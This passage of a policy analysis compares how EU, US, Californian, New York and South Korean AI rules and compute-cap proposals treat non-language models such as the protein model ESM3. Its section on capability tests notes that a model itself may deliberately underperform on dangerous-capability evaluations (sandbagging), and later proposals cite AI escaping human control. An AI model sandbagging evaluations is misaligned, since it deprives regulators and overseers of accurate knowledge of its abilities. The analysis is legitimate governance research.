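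Hopkins finds this hard to reconcile with the Act's concern about biological weapons. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists biological attacks as a systemic risk, and Annex XIII gives "biological sequences" as an example of a type of input or output. In her view, chatbots mainly increase the number of people who might succeed in an attack, while biological models could also make the worst attacks far more destructive. The claim about more destructive attacks is partly a forecast about future models.

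She proposes that the Commission's AI Office clarify the guidelines in one of two ways:

- It could count protein sequences as language. The criterion does not say that the language has to be human, and "natural language" appears only in the examples. Amino acids combine into meaningful sequences somewhat as words combine into sentences.
- It could accept generality within biology. ESM3 would then qualify under the exception for models that fail the criterion but perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Hopkins argues that it communicates in proteins, stores biological knowledge and reasons across sequence, structure and function, which are the abilities that the Commission values in language models.

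Either way, she wants general guidance, because decisions on individual models could be inconsistent and would leave out any model that nobody brings to the AI Office's attention.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and based on the model's documentation, and that their scheme simplifies practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access.

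Their easiest short-term remedy is for the Commission to interpret "generality" more broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it. They would prefer that the Commission's guidelines be revised too. They also suggest amending the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, though that would take much longer. Other laws could also help. The EU's export controls cover some biotechnology but do not list biological AI models, and the proposed European Biotech Act could include rules for them.

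### The version that anyone can download

The two analyses differ on which ESM3 model took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07×10^24 FLOP for the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters, while Hopkins gives 10^24 FLOP for the largest, which has 98 billion.

The Commission's formula suggests that Hopkins is right. Qureshi and colleagues report 771 billion tokens of training data, so one pass through the data would take the small model 6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion, or about 6.5×10^21 FLOP. The small model would need about 165 passes to reach their figure, while the largest model would need between two and three.

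Anyone can download and run the smallest version, while the company offers the larger two only through an online service with safety filters. If training the smallest version took much less than 10^23 FLOP, it fails both parts of the Commission's criterion. Counting protein sequences as language would then cover the largest ESM3 but not the smallest, which Qureshi and colleagues consider the easiest to misuse. To cover the smallest version, the Commission would have to accept that it is general within biology, despite its small training run.

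### The case for the narrower reading

There is a good argument for leaving the guidelines as they are. If any sequence of symbols with meaningful combinations is a language, then chess notation is a language too, and the DeepMind chess transformer generates it. But the Commission listed chess models among those whose output does not meet the criterion, so it would need a further rule to count protein sequences as language while still excluding chess notation.

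The Commission's reason for singling out language also does not apply well to protein models. People have written about nearly every subject, so a model trained to predict text learns some law, medicine and programming. A model trained to predict protein sequences learns a great deal about proteins and may "communicate" and "reason" in a loose sense, but it cannot explain a contract or plan a journey.

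The Commission also wanted conditions that are "simple to check", because many developers have to work out whether the Act applies to them. Deciding whether a biological model is general enough would take expert judgement. However, a compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP would already exclude nearly all of the academic models in Epoch AI's database, which weakens this argument.

Of Hopkins's two remedies, redefining language is the weaker, because it would distort the guidelines. The Commission clearly had text and speech in mind. The appeal to generality fits the Act better, because the legislators did not require the distinct tasks to come from different fields. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict structures, find sequences that fold into a given shape and label functions. A biologist might call these four distinct tasks, while someone outside the field might see a single task of filling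 in the missing parts of a protein's description.

Hopkins also argues that narrow biological models should count as general because their outputs are useful to other models. For example, one model might design a virus genome and another might predict how harmful it is. But by this reasoning a calculator would also count as general, since its outputs are useful to many other programs.

Her best evidence that the legislators wanted the law to cover biological models is the phrase "biological sequences" in Annex XIII. The phrase would still have a purpose on the narrow reading, because it could refer to a language model that also handles DNA or proteins. But if the legislators were worried about weapons, it is odd to regulate that model and not a specialist model that designs proteins better.

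People worry about ESM3 because of its possible consequences, but the Act lets the Commission act on a model's consequences only if the model is also general-purpose. Amending the Act to remove that condition would be cleaner than stretching the term "general-purpose" to cover narrow models because they are dangerous.

### Robot-control models

A robot-control model built on a language model may not legally count as a new model. Under the guidelines, a model begins with its large initial training run, and it legally remains the same model whatever the same developer does to it afterwards. Google DeepMind built RT-2 on Google's own models. If the base model was general-purpose, the robot version would presumably count as part of it, even though its main output is movement.

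The rules are different when another company does the robot training. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines, that company takes on a model developer's duties for the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a base model with GPT-4's estimated compute, that is about 7×10^24 FLOP. The company then has to document its own changes and the new training data, but not the whole model.

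If a developer trained a robot model from scratch on movement alone, with no language, it would be in the same position as GraphCast.

### Rules that depend on use

Other parts of the Act apply to AI systems according to how people use them, regardless of generality or training compute. Companies that offer video generators must ensure that software can recognise the output as AI-generated, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Safety rules for machinery can apply to robots. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 moved AI in machinery to a separate regulation, and that the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation by August 2028.

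Most AI systems fall under none of these rules. When the Commission prepared the Act, it estimated that about 85% would face no requirements. AlphaZero is surely among them, and so is GraphCast unless someone uses it in an area the Act treats as high-risk, such as critical infrastructure. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Hopkins argues that the largest version of ESM3 does not qualify, because it is a commercial product.

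### The state of the European rules in 2026

The thresholds have not changed since 2025. At the end of July 2026, Mayer Brown described 10^23 FLOP as the current lower threshold. There is more pressure to change the higher one, 10^25 FLOP. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, and that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to a change, although it can adjust the threshold without a new law.

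Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

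Providers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For older systems such as ESM3, the dispute is therefore mostly about which requirements will apply to the next versions.

### California, New York and South Korea

Several laws outside Europe start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To be a foundation model, a model must meet three conditions:

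- its developer trained it on a broad data set
- its developer designed it for generality of output
- people can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks

California's law does not mention language. A protein model trained with more than 10^26 operations would therefore raise the same question there as ESM3 does in Europe, but California has no equivalent of the Commission's criterion to suggest an answer. AlphaZero would be unlikely to qualify at any size, because it learned each game from its own play and outputs only moves.

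The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and cheaper models trained on the outputs of such a model. It did not require models to be general-purpose, so a weather model above both thresholds would have qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law, and it applies from 2027.

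South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26 FLOP as the minimum for its safety duties on the largest AI systems. Like New York's original text, it does not limit those duties to systems that produce language.

### The US order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 under which developers can voluntarily give federal agencies 30 days to review new "covered frontier models" before release. *Five Things*, a biosecurity newsletter, describes the review as classified and focused on cybersecurity, with the National Security Agency playing a central role in building the benchmarks (mattsbiodefense, 2026).

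The review does not cover biological risks, whereas the revoked 2023 order set a separate threshold for biological models. The biological capabilities of a protein model like ESM3 would therefore not trigger a review, whatever the model's size. The other non-language systems compared here are also unlikely to be reviewed, since none is known for finding or exploiting weaknesses in software.

### The example systems under each rule

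The table applies the binding rules to each system as if its developer were releasing it today. "10^26 rules" refers to the laws of California, New York and South Korea. Where a developer has not published a system's training compute, the result relies on Epoch AI's estimate.

| System | EU: general-purpose? | EU: systemic risk? | 10^26 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes: generates text, above 10^23 FLOP | Presumed: above 10^25 FLOP, but open to rebuttal | No: about 2×10^25 FLOP |
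| AlphaZero | No: produces only moves, and is narrow | No: not general-purpose | No: too little compute |
| AlphaFold | No: produces only protein structures | No: not general-purpose | No: too little compute |
| ESM3, largest version | Probably not: no human language, though its generality is disputed | Only if the Commission accepts it as general-purpose and designates it | No: about 10^24 FLOP |
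| ESM3, downloadable version | Probably not: no human language, and apparently below 10^23 FLOP | Same as the largest version | No: too little compute |
| GraphCast | No: produces only forecasts, and is narrow | No: not general-purpose | No: too little compute |
| Veo 3 | Yes: turns text into video, apparently above 10^23 FLOP | Presumed if above 10^25 FLOP, but open to rebuttal | Unclear: no compute figure |
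| Tiny Recursive Model | No: produces only puzzle grids, and far below 10^23 FLOP | No: not general-purpose | No: too little compute |
| Robot-control model from the developer of its base model | Yes, if the base model is | Depends on the total compute, or on designation | Depends on the total compute |

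## Choosing a cutoff when every measure errs

Under the European rules, the developer of a model that writes essays has more legal duties than the developer of one that designs proteins, regardless of which model is easier to misuse. Any other cutoff would also misclassify some models, so a regulator has to decide which errors to tolerate.

A cutoff should sort systems before any of them does harm. It should also be quick to apply, because experts can't spend months on every model that a university laboratory produces. And it has to keep working when developers have a reason to avoid it. A measure may track danger well until a law depends on it and developers start targeting it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

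### Four measures compared

The main candidates for the measure behind a cutoff are training compute, benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities and the number of users. A test for a dangerous capability checks whether a system can help with a specific harmful task, such as designing a toxin or breaking into a computer network.

| Measure | When a regulator can know it | Who can check it | How a developer can evade it | Use for non-language models |
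|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | The company that rents out the chips | Leave operations out of the count, or use more compute at run time | Works for all, but the same figure means different things in different fields |
| Benchmark scores | Once there is a model to test | Anyone with enough access to the model | Make the model do badly, or pick tests that don't suit it | Only if the system can take the test |
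| Tests for a dangerous capability | Once there is a model to test | Specialists with access to the model | Hide the ability, or make little effort to find it | Works if someone has written a test for that danger |
| Number of users | After release | Auditors with access to the company's records | Divide one product into several | Works for all, but misses harm that takes only one user |

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures on similar questions, in what they call a first-pass ranking. The measures most closely tied to risk tended to be the hardest to use. Risk estimates, which combine the probability of harm with its severity, got "high" for their correlation with risk but "low" for ease of measurement. Actual harm got the same two ratings, and a regulator learns of it too late to prevent it.

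Heim and Koessler treat benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities as one category, but the difference matters for non-language models. GraphCast, which forecasts weather, cannot attempt most of the tasks in a general benchmark. A test for a dangerous capability measures how much a system would help someone cause a particular harm, such as designing a toxin, so an evaluator can apply it to both a chatbot and a protein model. The two systems may need different inputs, but the evaluator can judge the results by the same standard.

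As with the tests of Veo 3, failing these tests does not prove that a system lacks the ability. A developer, or even the model itself, may deliberately lower the score, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can also be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to test for.

European law already sets some cutoffs by number of users. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society. The AI Act also presumes that a general-purpose model has a high impact on the European market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users. Heim and Koessler think user numbers are a good guide to the risk of accidents but not to harm that occurs before release, for instance if someone steals the model. Users are also hard to count once a model is free to download.

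### Catching the harmless and missing the harmful

Two models from the European debate show how a training-compute cutoff can err in both directions. One of the European Commission's examples is a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and only transcribes speech. The downloadable version of the protein model ESM3 apparently took less than 10^22 FLOP, yet Qureshi and colleagues consider it the easiest version to misuse. If they are right, a limit of 10^23 FLOP with no other conditions would cover the harmless transcription model and miss the potentially harmful protein model.

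Raising the limit to 10^25 FLOP would exempt the transcription model, but also the largest version of ESM3. Lowering it to 10^21 FLOP would cover the downloadable version, along with the transcription model and the work of hundreds of academic groups. The downloadable version took less compute than the transcription model, so any compute limit that covers the first also covers the second. Because compute ranks these two systems in the wrong order, changing the limit can only trade one error for the other.

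A test for toxin design would probably rank these two models correctly, but it would still need a pass mark, which involves the same trade-off. Evaluators who count any textbook knowledge of toxins as dangerous will flag nearly every chatbot, but if they require a complete, working design, they may miss a model that completes most of the design and leaves the last step to a skilled user.

How much harm an error does depends on what the law requires of the systems it covers. Having to notify a regulator about a harmless transcription model is a nuisance, but a ban would destroy the product. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend attaching only light and provisional duties to crude measures, and reserving burdensome or final ones for measures that track risk more closely. They add that stricter requirements should generally come with a higher threshold.

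### "Above GPT-4" in 2026

A cutoff tied to GPT-4 has become much broader since 2023 without any change in its wording. Epoch AI's index, which infers one ability score from many benchmarks, rates GPT-4 at 125.8 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. The index's formula predicts that a model at GPT-4's level would score between 1% and 2% on ARC-AGI and one at Astra's level about 99%.

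Many ordinary language models now lie between the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, already scored 130, above GPT-4. A rule covering everything "more powerful than GPT-4" would include all of them.

The two usual readings of the phrase, by training compute and by capability, also no longer give the same result. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4×10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. It is therefore well below GPT-4 by compute, but hardly anyone would call it less capable.

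Instead of staying fixed, a standard could move with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler describe a compute limit that would adjust automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. In mid-2025, that limit would have been 4.6×10^25 FLOP, based on Grok-3, and the rule would no longer have covered GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was no safer than before.

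Regulators have good reason to lower a compute limit when better training methods let developers get more capability from the same compute. They can raise it if they learn that models of a certain size pose little danger, or if society gets better at dealing with such models.

Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a fixed limit, but a model at the limit is no more dangerous than before. Raising the limit would spare smaller developers from regulation but increase risk.

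The choice of standard should depend on the risk it is meant to address. A fixed standard makes sense if the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger doesn't shrink when a competitor releases a better model. But if the worry is that the newest systems may have abilities nobody has seen before, the standard has to rise as the most capable systems improve.

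A specialist model, such as a protein model, can eventually cross a fixed compute limit if its developers keep scaling up, but a limit that follows the largest language models moves away from it. Heim and Koessler report that the training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If the limit rose at that pace, the protein model's training compute would have to grow as fast just to stay the same distance from it.

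A regulator could instead define a separate frontier for each field, so that protein models are compared only with other protein models. But the best chess program would then always be at the frontier of its field, and so subject to the rule, however little it affected safety.

### Compute first, tests second

Heim and Koessler propose using a compute limit as a filter. Developers of general-purpose models above the limit would notify the authorities and test their models, and the results would determine which safety measures the models need. Developers could take some precautions from the start, such as protecting the model against theft, and drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

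Other regulators work similarly. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological assessment only if it does.

Suppose that ten of 1,000 new models are dangerous. A compute limit selects 50 models for testing, including six of the dangerous ones, and the tests identify five of those six. Evaluators avoid testing 950 models, but they miss five dangerous ones. Even perfect tests would have caught only one of these five, because the limit excluded the other four from testing.

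Dangerous models that go untested are more likely to be small biological models than large language models. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and expect other rules to deal with part of the problem.

A regulator could also bring models into the testing stage based on their purpose. For example, the developer of any model for designing viruses or predicting toxicity would have to notify the authorities, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. RAND's index of biological tools shows that experts can sort tools by function, though this took considerable work. The list of purposes would have to be short and specific, or the rule would cover much of academic biology.

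### What experts thought in 2024

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts in government, business, universities and civil society how they would set such cutoffs. Of the 379 people they invited in September and October 2024, 166 took part, though not all of them answered every question. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

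| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
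| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents broadly agreed that there should be several kinds of threshold for different purposes. They clearly favoured thresholds based on capabilities (1.13), though they also agreed that the limitations of current tests make such thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21). They also gave a high rating to "future-proof" thresholds, by which Schuett and colleagues meant that regulators should update thresholds frequently. That rating counts against fixing a standard permanently at GPT-4.

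Respondents disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute. Much of the disagreement over compute was between the private sector and everyone else. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on using compute to identify systems for further scrutiny, while the others averaged 0.79. The gap may be partly because companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, but they may also have seen more small models perform well. Only about a fifth of respondents were from the private sector, so their averages are rough.

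One of the 45 participants in a separate public consultation warned that a compute limit set too low would subject too many models to reporting, and that a limit set too high would become "a decorative measure".

The survey is decent evidence of support for filtering by compute and then testing. But it provides little evidence about non-language models, because Schuett and colleagues defined advanced AI as highly capable systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and they did not ask respondents how to classify AlphaFold. They also assumed in their questions that thresholds were worth having, which some respondents doubted.

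### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, proposed a more detailed scheme in February 2025. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* asks whether a system is strong in three respects:

- autonomy, meaning that it can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human supervision
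- generality, meaning that it has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones
- intelligence, meaning that it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general model

The number of strengths determines the system's tier, except at the top, where compute takes over.

| Tier | Condition | Before training | Before release |
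|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strengths | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One strength | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two strengths | Registration | Approval of an assessment that puts a limit on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that the system meets its specifications |
| 4 | Over 10^27 FLOP to train, or over 10^20 FLOP per second to run | Prohibited | Prohibited |

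The ban in Tier 4 would last until countries agreed to lift it.

Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, the protein model AlphaFold is level with GPT-4 and the game player MuZero is above it, which is an odd answer to the question that the pause letter left open. AlphaFold is in Tier 1, the second-lowest, because it is strong only in intelligence. GPT-4 counts as strong only in generality, so it belongs in Tier 1 too. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, counts as strong in both, so it reaches at least Tier 2, alongside OpenAI's o3.

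MuZero's rating for generality is debatable. Its training method can master many games without being told the rules, but each trained network plays only the game it practised. A regulation would have to specify whether it applies to the method or the network. Veo 3 is also hard to classify. The institute lists image generators as examples of systems without strong generality, but part of its definition of strong generality is the ability to do tasks a system wasn't trained for, and Veo 3 can do many such visual tasks.

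Counting strengths also assigns weights, since each strength counts for one tier. The count leaves out what a system is good at. A chess program, AlphaFold and a model that designs toxins can all be in Tier 1 because each matches or beats experts at one task. The chess program would need a government safety audit in every country where people could use it, and the toxin model would face no requirements before training. The audit might reveal the toxin model's danger before release, but only if the auditors had a suitable test.

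Tier 4 applies regardless of the three strengths. A weather model that took more than 10^27 FLOP to train would be illegal even if it had neither autonomy nor generality.

### Hard limits on compute

Anthony Aguirre, who is affiliated with the same institute, defends a limit of this kind in a personal essay, *Close the Gates* (2024). He argues that countries should not build general-purpose AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. His example of a limit is 10^26 FLOP for training, about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, combined with a limit on how fast a model may run.

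The 2024 essay sets a speed limit of 10^16 FLOP per second. According to leaked figures that Aguirre cites, GPT-4 needs about 5.6×10^14 FLOP to produce one token, and he assumes that human thought corresponds to about 7 tokens per second. Under the limit, GPT-4 could produce about 18 tokens per second, or about two and a half times the human rate. The 2025 version, *Keep the Future Human*, raises the caps to 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model, the same figures as in Tier 4. The new speed limit is 10,000 times higher, so a model like GPT-4 could run far faster than human thought without exceeding it.

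Aguirre expects that a training cap would not restrict specialist models, because they need so little compute. He estimates that AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4, which would be about 2×10^20 FLOP. He wants developers to combine such specialists with general models of modest ability, so that people can follow what the parts communicate to each other. No single network would then be both very general and superhuman, but the combination could be. He concedes that enough networks, carefully connected, might recreate the danger the cap is meant to prevent.

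Chips would enforce the limits by reporting how much computation they perform and requesting permission to continue. Aguirre considers it an advantage that supervisors would not see the data or the model. However, a meter that measures only the amount of computation cannot distinguish a language model from a weather model. He acknowledges that scientific computing would be among the fields outside AI most affected by the limits, though he thinks regulators could deal with this.

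The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Since nobody knows how much compute that would take, they would rather set the limits too low than too high.

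Existing models could stay in use. If their developers wanted to train them again, the limits would sort them roughly as follows:

| Training compute | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | AlphaFold (on Aguirre's estimate), the downloadable ESM3, the Tiny Recursive Model |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | The protein model xTrimoPGLM |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Veo 3 |

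The largest version of ESM3 used about 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the upper limit. Unlike a cutoff at GPT-4's level, these limits would affect some specialist models, so the agreement needs its exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. The downloadable version of ESM3 would not need an exception. Whoever grants one to a protein model would have to decide whether the model is safe, which they cannot tell from its training compute.

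The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but need about four years to reach 10^24. A secret group could therefore train a fairly large protein model but would struggle to train a large language model.

Scher and colleagues do not expect fixed limits to hold on their own. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, developers could have matched GPT-4 with 10^24 FLOP less than three years after its release, and could do so with 10^22 FLOP by about 2030. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more efficient or more capable, but is meant to leave narrow applications alone. Research on the two would be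 very hard to separate in practice, since GPT-4 and many protein models are both based on the transformer.

Both proposals target general systems that could escape human control. A compute cap is a poor way to guard against a different danger, specialist models that help people make weapons.

### Rules for companies

A law could also apply to companies without ranking their individual models. The revoked US order of 2023 did this in part by requiring reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity, regardless of which models ran on them. Heim has proposed requiring large providers of computing power to check who their customers are. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold can justify firm duties in this case because it affects only a handful of well-resourced companies.

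Regulating companies by how much they spend on AI would avoid the need to compare each system with GPT-4. Google and its DeepMind laboratory built AlphaZero, AlphaFold, GraphCast, Veo 3 and RT-2. A law could cover all five by requiring every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI to protect its models against theft, report serious incidents and assess its own risks.

Under a cutoff based on company size, a small biology start-up could escape the rule even if its model were more dangerous than anything Google makes. A cutoff based on total revenue would also apply to Samsung, which sells phones and televisions, and so to its 7-million-parameter Tiny Recursive Model. Spending on AI would be a better criterion, but companies could move some of it to subsidiaries or partners.

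A company rule also works poorly for models that anyone can download. The original developer may have to follow the rule, while a small group that retrains the model for a harmful purpose does not.

A company rule would not remove the need for tests either. Google would still have to decide which of its models to check for biological risks. It would know far more about them than a regulator could learn from a compute figure, but it would also have a commercial interest in the answer, so outside auditors would need the right to examine its decision.
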